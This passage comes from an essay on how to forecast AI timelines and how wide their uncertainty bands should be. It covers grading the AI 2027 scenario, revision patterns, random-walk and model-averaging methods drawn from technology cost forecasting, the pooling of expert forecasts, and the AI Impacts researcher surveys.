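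The two kinds of error call for different corrections. Simon and Minsky needed to put more probability on late dates, and critics of short timelines usually ask for the same correction today. That correction would not have improved the panel's time horizon forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that an 80% time horizon of eight hours would be reached by the end of 2030. From 1.5 hours in April 2026, that requires 2.4 doublings in 56 months, or one about every 23 months. Even METR's slowest trend line has a doubling time of six and a half months, and extending it from Mythos Preview's result reaches eight hours around the start of 2027. If progress comes anywhere near that line, a forecast range that extends from 2030 only toward later dates will miss the actual date.

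### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimates that, overall, progress on quantitative measures in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions for that year were on schedule.

The figure depends heavily on what the team counted and how. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. The team preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate. Individual results were also far apart:

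- The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the team's timelines model, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph that it had published.

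The team converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timetable. The scenario's most dramatic year begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which puts the start of that phase in December 2027. The AI Futures Project moved the date to mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and labour.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise and found a pace of 70% to 90%. This time they left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly wrong one on SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power in late 2025, so part of the improvement may come from grading different predictions. Their worst error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise, when a survey showed that it had not. They also judged that the Chinese government had not consolidated its AI companies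 as the scenario described.

*AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast overall, but it underestimated revenue in 2026. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. He still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined. These comparisons don't measure overconfidence directly, because a scenario describes one course of events and gives no uncertainty intervals. A pace below 1 shows only that the scenario predicted events somewhat too early. The authors also chose the measures and graded themselves, although they published the individual results for others to check.

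### What revisions can reveal

We can test some forecasts before the milestone arrives by looking at how they change. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 but expects to say 60% next year, they should say 60% now. Good forecasters therefore shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions, and a long series of revisions in the same direction suggests bias.

The size of forecast revisions can also suggest overconfidence. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts with probability p, the squared changes from then until the answer is known should add up to p × (1 − p) on average. Starting from 30%, that is 0.21. Moving to 60% and back to 30% adds 0.18 without bringing the forecaster any closer to the answer. One such swing could be bad luck, but a forecaster who makes them often is probably overreacting to news and too confident in each new estimate.

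In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put the first general AI system about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 the median date was 2031, and over the following year it moved back to about 2033. The users who answer the question change over time, so the median can move without individuals changing their minds.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026) makes the same comparison for two individuals. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022, then moved later, to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then also moved later. The company FutureSearch (2026) observed that the *AI 2027* team drifted toward FutureSearch's more conservative forecast during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" early in 2026.

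Most of the early revisions moved the forecasts to sooner dates, which suggests that both men's first forecasts were too late. In 2021 Lifland agreed with an estimate of slightly more than a 10% chance by 2036. Four years later his median was 2031, around the early edge of his old 80% interval. That is a large change, but it is a change from one opinion to another, and both may be wrong.

Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the report's assumptions held up remarkably well but that its central estimate, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. This judgement, too, is based on what forecasters believe today, because AGI has not yet arrived.

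### One year is not a forecast

Newspapers make forecasts harder to compare when they reduce a probability distribution to a single year. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, some articles about *AI 2027* compared the authors' old mode with a new median, and some attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the team's website had calculated from Lifland's settings.

Comparing a mode with a median exaggerates how much Kokotajlo's forecast changed. His median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a revision of about two and a half years. Measuring from the earlier mode, the middle of 2027, makes it about three and a half.

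A forecaster's headline date, the one judged most likely, can also prove wrong without counting much against the full probability distribution. In the forecast that Ord reproduced, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AGI would arrive by his most likely date. If that date passes without AGI, his logarithmic score is ln(0.73), or −0.31, which is only a little worse than the −0.05 of someone who had said 5%. If AGI does arrive by then, Kokotajlo scores −1.31 and the sceptic −3.00.

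The same problem makes expert panels' timelines look shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert date for AGI is 2050, but this assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately.

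### Why short-range results settle so little

Most of the questions with known answers concern the same few years and the same few companies. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, scores in mathematics, programming and science all rose, so one surprise produced several errors. If every pair of errors on n questions has a correlation of ρ, the n questions provide as much evidence about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), the four AI results from the 2022 tournament would provide as much evidence as about 1.4 independent questions.

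Benchmarks also differ from the milestones being forecast. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can automate research. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark progress may still expect the Automated Coder too early, if the remaining obstacles take longer than they think, or too late, as the rise in revenue suggests. Similarly, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that a 2016 survey of AI researchers had been about right overall on specific milestones, but that doesn't show the same researchers were right about human-level AI.

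In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also showed no clear link to views about long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks is limited evidence about who is right on more distant questions. One unresolved question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their logarithmic scores will be almost the same if he doesn't (−0.01 and −0.09), but −4.61 and −2.41 if he does, a larger gap than any of the four AI results so far has produced.

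## Statistical methods for widening the band

Few long-range AI forecasts have known outcomes, so forecasters can't check how wide their intervals should have been. They can instead calculate a band from past data. Several statistical methods give wider bands than a single fitted curve because each lets something vary that the curve holds fixed.

### The trend and the next measurement

A confidence interval for a trend shows how precisely the data locate the trend line. A prediction interval shows where a future measurement is likely to fall, so it also has to allow for the scatter of measurements around the line. A timeline forecasts when a real AI system will reach a milestone, so it needs a prediction interval.

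For a straight line through n points with typical scatter s, the two standard errors at date x are:

- for the line: s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)
- for a new measurement: s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here x̄ is the average date in the data and S is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from that average.

In an invented example, a forecaster has ten yearly measurements of a time horizon, which typically lie half a doubling from the fitted trend line. Three years after the last measurement, the standard error is 0.44 doublings for the line and 0.67 for a new measurement. Monthly measurements over the same ten years would reduce these to about 0.13 and 0.52, if the monthly deviations were independent. With enough data, the forecaster can locate the line almost exactly, but individual measurements will still scatter around it.

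METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 gave a seven-month range for when AI would reach a one-month time horizon. This range is a confidence interval that reflects only uncertainty about the slope. If individual results also scattered by half a doubling, the range would widen to about 11 months, but it would still exclude February 2028, the central date from METR's long-run trend.

Resampling can replace these formulas. Suppose a time horizon doubled 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 times in five successive years. A program draws five of these figures at random, with repeats allowed, averages them, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty in the growth rate. But no average can be below 2 or above 4, and an average of exactly 2 comes up only once in 3,125 rounds on average. The estimate therefore gives zero probability to growth of one doubling a year,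 which could happen if funding collapsed.

With only five figures, resampling gives a standard error about 11% lower than the usual formula does. Drawing each year separately also breaks up runs of fast and slow years. Forecasters can keep these runs together by drawing blocks of consecutive years, but seven years of AI data contain very few separate blocks.

To get a prediction interval, the program must also add scatter to each simulated future value. Many forecasters take that scatter from the deviations around their fitted line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites several studies in which this made the intervals too narrow. The line is fitted to pass as close as possible to past points, so future points will usually lie further from it. Even when done correctly, resampling captures parameter uncertainty and ordinary noise, but not doubt about the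 curve's shape or the path of development.

### Borrowing errors from other technologies

Farmer and Lafond's own method sets the band by how wrong similar forecasts have been in the past. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock, n_t, with standard deviation σ. The same equation works for the logarithm of performance. An ordinary trend line predicts a return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, growth instead continues from the lower level.

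The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast then has two sources of error. The future shocks add up, which contributes τσ² to the variance. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with variance σ²/m, and multiplying that mistake by τ years contributes τ²σ²/m. Together they give:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, the errors grow like this:

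| Years ahead | Variance from shocks, in units of σ² | Variance from the estimated rate, in units of σ² | Standard error compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 times |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 9.1 times |

The two parts are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than its data go back, most of its uncertainty is about the growth rate. Having to estimate σ widens the band again. With five past changes, an 80% interval extends 1.53 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.28 if σ were known.

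Farmer and Lafond tested this on past data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each technology, they started from a past year, used only the previous five yearly changes, and forecast its cost for every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's recent volatility so that they could combine the errors of slow and fast technologies.

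The errors grew over time much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by letting shocks carry over from one year to the next:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

They set θ at 0.63, so 63% of each year's shock, v, reappears in the following year's change. When the forecast is based on five past annual changes, the standard error five years ahead is 3.7 times the standard error one year ahead, compared with 2.9 times if shocks don't carry over.

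They chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. Direct estimates for the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, and bands based on that value were still too narrow. The larger value probably makes up for other faults in the model, such as growth rates that change over time. Choosing the value this way is a reasonable way to get a band of the right width, but it doesn't explain why the errors were so large.

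Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide the corrected bands are. They estimated from 33 yearly changes that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, but gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their figures imply a median 2030 price at 18% of the 2013 price, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 140%.

So far the price has stayed well inside that band. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that panels cost about $0.26 per watt in 2023, roughly 70% less than in 2013. The median forecast implied a fall of 63%. The paper also reports that renewable energy costs have typically fallen within the method's 95% forecast intervals, though Farmer helped develop the method.

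Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and statistical forecasts from various past years with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The statistical models' ranges contained the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were more accurate. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, which Meng and colleagues attribute to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. In the original test of 53 technologies, progress was, if anything, slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons. A band that is the right width on average can therefore still be biased for a particular group of technologies.

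### What the random walk gives for AI

To use the method for a timeline, a forecaster needs the chance that the time horizon has passed a threshold by each date. If the threshold is D doublings away, σ is known and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance after τ years is:

P = Φ((μτ − D) / (σ√(τ + τ²/m)))

Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Farmer and Lafond use almost the same calculation to estimate the chance that solar panels become cheaper than a rival technology.

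GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, so a work year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the median date is May 2028. The width of the band depends on σ, which nobody can estimate well from AI data alone. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress also had larger shocks, and fitted two curves to this relationship. Extended to AI's growth rate, one gives a σ of about 1.3 doublings a year and the other about 2.6. If the growth rate comes from three years of data, the basic formula gives these 80% intervals:

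| Yearly shock (σ) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 doublings | October 2027 | May 2028 | August 2029 |
| 2.6 doublings | June 2027 | May 2028 | July 2032 |

Two curves that both fit past technologies reasonably well thus put the end of the band almost three years apart. The fastest-improving technology in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by somewhat more than half each year. AI's time horizon grows about tenfold a year, far outside the range that Farmer and Lafond tested. Their data also measure costs, which are a different kind of quantity from a time horizon.

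The measure also has to keep the same meaning for years. A watt of solar capacity does, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years. When σ has to be estimated, the formula needs at least four yearly changes, so most benchmarks become useless before it can be used. A scale that combines many tests lasts longer, but Ho and colleagues think theirs probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

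Although the random walk has only two main parameters, its errors reflect some structural and path uncertainty, because some of the 53 technologies went through changes of trend. But Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 other technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to exclude using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The error bands therefore contain little evidence about stalls like nuclear power's, which a forecaster may fear for AI.

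### Averaging over several curves

The random walk assumes steady growth on average. Model averaging allows for other curve shapes. The forecaster lists the plausible shapes and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In each simulated future, a program picks a shape at random according to the weights, draws the numbers that the shape needs, adds noise and records the arrival date. After thousands of runs, the recorded dates form the forecast. For three shapes, the chance of arrival by date t is:

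P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t)

Averaging the probabilities from different forecasts keeps the extreme dates. Averaging the dates instead would turn forecasts of 2028 and 2048 into a single forecast of 2038.

Suppose the three shapes give these invented chances of arrival:

| Shape | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Exponential | 5% | 70% | 98% |
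| Levelling off | 2% | 20% | 40% |

If the accelerating curve always has a weight of 30%, and the other two share the rest, the pooled forecast becomes:

| Weight on levelling off | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 75% | 96% |
| 20% | 12% | 68% | 87% |
| 40% | 11% | 58% | 75% |

The early end hardly moves, and the median stays before the end of 2030 in every case. But the chance that the milestone has not arrived by 2040 rises from 4% to 25%. The 90th percentile falls before 2040 with a weight of 5% and after 2040 with a weight of 20%.

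Forecasters can use data to adjust the weights. In the standard Bayesian method, they multiply each initial weight by the probability of the observed results under that shape, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This works well when the shapes predict different past results, but early in an S-curve they predict nearly the same ones. Suppose an exponential starts with a weight of 80% and a levelling curve with 20%. If the observed results are 1.1 times as probable under the exponential, the levelling curve's weight falls only to 18.5%, so the late end of the band still depends mainly on the initial judgement.

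A forecaster who weights every model equally can also favour one shape of curve unintentionally, by including more versions of it. For example, if the models are one exponential, one curve that levels off and four slightly different accelerating curves, the accelerating curves get two thirds of the total weight. To avoid this, the forecaster can divide the weight first among the broad shapes and then among the versions of each.

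Energy forecasts show that such choices matter in real cases too. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that several defensible models gave materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer found something similar for wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. A single curve fitted to the total would keep falling, whereas separate curves for the two parts give a total that levels off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

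The same could happen with AI if a milestone needs several abilities that improve at different speeds. Halstead, for example, worries that coding ability might improve faster than reliability and judgement. Total progress would then slow as the lagging ability became the main obstacle, even though neither trend had changed.

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they level off when a test runs out of difficult questions, even if ability keeps growing. A program that chooses weights by fit could then favour the levelling curve because of the test's limit rather than a slowdown in ability. S-curves are hard to estimate even without this problem. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard methods and develops an alternative that uses regularities in how earlier technologies spread. AI capability has no comparable set of finished cases from which to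 guess a ceiling.

### When all the models share a mistake

Model averaging captures structural uncertainty among the curve shapes on the list and can include parameter uncertainty within each, but no choice of weights corrects an error that all the curves share. Suppose every curve in the example starts from a time horizon that is eight times too long, because the test tasks are much easier than real work. Each curve then needs three more doublings. At four months per doubling, the exponential curve's date is a year too early, and the other two dates are also too early.

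Models can share errors even when they use different inputs. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared a model based on time with Wright's law, which is based on cumulative production. Across 51 technologies, the two models' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Production had grown so steadily that it provided almost the same information as the date. Averaging the two models would therefore have reduced the error very little.

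A shared starting value can skew even a large collection of forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their solar cost forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which climate researchers use to study the economy, energy and climate together. More than 85% of the scenarios had solar costs above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median for 2040, and none fell below their 15th percentile. Many of the scenarios started from outdated solar costs that were too high. After they corrected the starting values, most of the scenarios agreed well with their median.

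The scenarios may still be right about 2040, even though another forecast disagrees with them. However, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models of this type have overestimated the cost of renewable energy. Counting 570 scenarios as 570 separate opinions would have been a very misleading way to measure the uncertainty.

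A useful check for AI timelines is to list the inputs that all the forecasting models share, such as METR's measurements or Anthropic's staff surveys, and change each one in every model at once. The uncertainty band should include the resulting shift in forecast dates as well as the differences between the models.

### Adding breaks in the trend

Unlike the curves so far, a structural-break model allows for sudden changes. It assigns each future year a probability that growth will speed up, slow down or stop. In each simulated future, a break can occur at the start of any year. If one does, the program draws a new growth rate and continues from the level already reached.

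Take an invented yearly chance of 10%. When a break comes, growth is equally likely to double, halve or stop, and it then stays at the new rate. Without a break, one milestone is two years away and another is five:

| What happens before arrival | Two years away | Five years away |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 81% | 59% |
| Growth doubles, arrival is early | 6% | 14% |
| Growth halves, arrival is late | 6% | 14% |
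| Growth stops, no arrival | 6% | 14% |

For the nearer milestone, the 80% interval runs from two to three years. For the further one, it starts at four years and has no upper end, because the total chance of arrival is only 86%. Its median is still exactly five years. Breaks can therefore change a band greatly without moving its median, provided that faster and slower futures are about equally likely.

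The yearly chance of a break is hard to estimate from AI's own history. One break in seven years suggests a rate of about 14%, but the 90% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 50%, so the record hardly limits which rate a forecaster can choose.

It is also unclear how many breaks there have been. On artificial data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting breaks usually detected a real doubling in speed within two or three months. But its false-alarm rate averaged 38%, and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct at the average false-alarm rate. The speed-up of April 2024 was 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm.

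A change of test can also look like a break in the trend. METR's new set of tasks made its trend steeper without any change in the AI models. Before counting a break, a forecaster should check whether it also appears on a test that did not change.

Borrowing break rates from other technologies gives more cases but requires a judgement about which technologies resemble AI. The breaks also vary in direction. Nuclear power in the United States stalled, while the energy technologies that Meng and colleagues studied mostly improved faster than the model forecasts.

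Breaks are the most direct way to put path uncertainty into a simulation, because each can stand for an event such as a loss of funding or a government programme. But the forecast may already account for some events. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but the errors they used to set θ include the effects of past breaks, so adding a full set of breaks to their band would count some of them twice. If a forecast is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, its simulation should leave out halts by companies and governments but keep breaks with other causes.

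### Testing a method on the past

Backtesting checks whether any of these methods would have worked. The forecaster picks a past date, produces an interval using only the data available then, and compares it with what happened. Repeating this from many dates shows how often the intervals contained the outcome and whether the misses were mostly early or late.

If a forecaster's 80% intervals contained only half the outcomes, and the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, making every interval 1.9 times as wide would raise coverage to 80%. If nearly all the misses were on the same side, the forecaster should first move the centre of the intervals.

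A backtest can easily make a method look more accurate than it is. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues describe unsound practices such as overfitting past data, selecting data in a biased way and adding ad hoc assumptions. A forecaster who tries 20 methods on the same history and reports the best one has partly fitted the method to that history. The usual remedy is to hold back some data for a final test, but AI forecasters have almost none to spare.

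A single surprise can also make several overlapping forecasts wrong. Five-year forecasts issued in 2010 and 2011, for example, share four years of events. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond generated artificial records with the same lengths as the real ones, ran their whole test on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the resulting range.

Records from different places can overlap in the same way. Baumgärtner and Farmer had data from 42 countries on the cost of building solar farms, excluding the panels. Costs moved together so closely that the data contained only about as much information as five independent series. Subtracting the global average raised the equivalent number to 15.

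AI's record is too short to test the long-range forecasts that matter most. Yearly figures from 2019 to 2026 give eight points. If each forecast uses five past changes, Farmer and Lafond's procedure allows three forecasts, two of them one year ahead and one two years ahead. Quarterly figures would allow more forecasts, but the record would still be too short to check one ten years ahead. Baumgärtner and Farmer had the same problem with global solar and wind costs. They had only two short series and thought testing on them would be meaningless, so they relied on earlier tests of other technologies.

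A single backtest can still serve as a stress test. Ho and colleagues deliberately started theirs just before reasoning models arrived, close to the worst date they could have picked. Their straight-line forecast was still only slightly too low, which is encouraging for forecasts one year ahead.

Applying such results to the 2030s requires a rule for how errors grow over time, such as Farmer and Lafond's formula. It also assumes that the next decade will bring the same kinds of surprise as the test period. METR's data include no collapse in funding, so forecasters who want the band to account for one have to estimate its probability from other technologies or from judgement.

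## Combining experts, writing scenarios and planning without one date

Statistical methods leave some numbers to judgement, such as the chance that funding for AI collapses. Experts can judge these numbers so differently that their forecast arrival dates are decades apart. A planner can combine their forecasts into one distribution or look for plans that work reasonably well whichever expert is right.

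### Ord's case for a broad band

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that most people should have neither short timelines nor long ones, but broad ones. His main argument has three premises:

1. Well-informed people disagree greatly about when AI will transform the world, and new evidence has not ended the disagreement.
2. When two people are equally well informed, each should expect the other to see more clearly about half the time.
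3. The experts come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

Ord concludes that the band should be wide, because a narrow one gives very little probability to dates that some of these people think likely. He adds that many experts already have wide bands. Even Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also cites a set of leading estimates from 2023 in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

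Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years (about 2029 to 2126). He gives roughly a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years.

The disagreement over AGI timelines has narrowed in years, but the long estimates are still several times as far away as the short ones. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who points out that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years and "long timelines" meant no sign of AGI for at least 30. Now the short estimates are under five years and many of the long ones are 10 to 20.

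Part of the disagreement over timelines is about what "AGI" means. In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, about 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years and 4% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Someone who thinks AGI exists and someone who expects it in 2030 may agree about everything today's systems can do. Disagreement over the definition is no reason to widen a forecast for a precisely defined milestone such as the Automated Coder.

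The claim that experts' own bands are wide also has exceptions. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder had a three-year band, though it was conditional and its milestone is narrower than Ord's. But the argument from disagreement matters more for someone with a band that narrow than for someone whose band already covers 50 years.

### Averaging probabilities instead of dates

The simplest way to combine experts is to average the probabilities they give for each date, as model averaging does with different curves. Suppose that three forecasters, called early, middle and late, each have a bell-shaped distribution:

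| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Middle forecaster | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Late forecaster | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
| Average of their dates | 2032 | 2038 | 2044 |
| Average of their probabilities | 2028 | 2035 | 2054 |

The early forecaster gives a 26% chance of arrival by 2028, the middle one about 4% and the late one almost nothing. These average 10%, so 2028 is the 10th percentile of the pooled forecast. Repeating the calculation for other dates gives the rest of the bottom row.

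Averaging the dates gives a 12-year band, narrower than the late forecaster's own. Under the pooled forecast, the milestone has only about a one-in-three chance of arriving within that band, even though it looks like an 80% interval. The pooled band is 26 years wide. By the law of total variance, disagreement between the forecasters accounts for three quarters of the pooled variance.

Averaging only the medians loses even more information. Three people who all expect 2038 have the same average median as these three, but a planner should treat the two groups very differently.

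### Are the experts equal and independent?

Ord's second premise applies only to people who are equally well informed. If the early forecaster in the example is better informed and gets 60% of the weight, with 20% for each of the others, the pooled median moves from 2035 to 2030, but the 90th percentile moves only from 2054 to 2050. The 90th percentile stays within the late forecaster's range of dates as long as that forecaster keeps more than 10% of the weight.

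A wide band can therefore be justified even if some forecasters are much more reliable than others. Rejecting it requires showing that the people who expect late dates deserve less than about a tenth of the weight. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for such weights. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, while superforecasters have that skill but know less about AI. A good record on short-range questions doesn't establish how much weight a forecaster deserves.

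Inside knowledge might justify giving some experts' forecasts more weight than others'. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers can see unreleased models and internal data, but they also work for businesses that benefit when investors expect fast progress. Their greater confidence could come from better evidence, their position, or both, and the interviews can't show which group is right.

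The experts are not independent either. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them err in the same direction. Yet Sarma and colleagues also treat the general move toward earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models, which they call independent methods. The people behind all three saw the release of ChatGPT and many of the same benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

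Shared errors are a reason to make the band wider than the spread of published forecasts. They are also a reason not to weight ten forecasts based on the same METR chart as ten separate opinions. When forecasters adjust their numbers toward other people's before publishing, pooling counts those other forecasts twice.

Averaging forecasts can give too cautious an answer when the experts know different things. Suppose two forecasters each start with even odds that a milestone will arrive by 2030. Each then sees separate evidence that is four times as likely if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't, and raises the probability to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 16 and say 94%. If both had seen the same evidence, 80% would be right. The statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging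 different calibrated probability forecasts always gives a miscalibrated, overly cautious result.

However, individual AI forecasters do not appear to be well calibrated. Most of the ranges Carlini collected were too narrow, so pooling would probably have improved them by widening them somewhat. The case for pooling is strongest for outsiders who read the same public evidence as everyone else. It is weaker for someone at an AI company who has seen important results that other forecasters have not, if those results bear on the date and not just on the company's next model.

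### What the AI Impacts surveys show

The largest attempt to pool researchers' views is the series of surveys by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which invited researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 15% took part. Each participant's answers paired three dates with three probabilities. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth skewed curve, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so the published date is when the pooled probability reaches 50%.

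| Year of survey | Participants | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 10% replied. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less at these venues.

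The average forecast for when AI could do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Individual answers still varied enormously. Grace and colleagues drew a narrower band around the average in 2023 than in 2022 only because a larger sample locates the average more precisely. Many researchers may not have realised how far apart their forecasts were, since 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

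The form of the question affected the forecasts as much as the news did. Half of the participants named the years in which they expected the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the same milestone, people who named years gave a 50% date 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities gave one 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys.

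The shift toward earlier dates is still real. Each date in the table gives the two question formats equal weight, and even the format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined answer a year before. The dates themselves are much less certain. Averaging more people's answers can't remove an error that the question causes in all of them, so a planner should allow for both formats when choosing a range of dates.

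The gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. The two questions differ in more than their wording. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which makes the answer a conditional forecast. Before answering the question about all occupations, participants consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated.

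The condition can't easily explain such a large gap. In 2023 the pooled chance for every task was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which suggests about 30% by 2037. For every occupation it was 10% by 2037. Disruption alone would explain the difference only if researchers thought it had about a two-in-three chance of preventing the milestone by 2037. It seems more likely that thinking about particular jobs makes people notice obstacles they miss when thinking about "every task". AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap.

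The central date from a wide pool of forecasts can still be far off. In 2023, the pooled 50% date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, but AI appears to have solved one within three years. The pooled forecast gave some probability to early dates, but a planner who used only the central date would have expected a solution in about 2050.

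### How scenarios differ from forecasts

A scenario describes a course that events could take, and planners use it to work out what they would do if it happened. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios, like the contingencies that defence planners choose because they are plausible, have serious consequences and demand preparation. Defence planners decide how they would respond to a war without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability.

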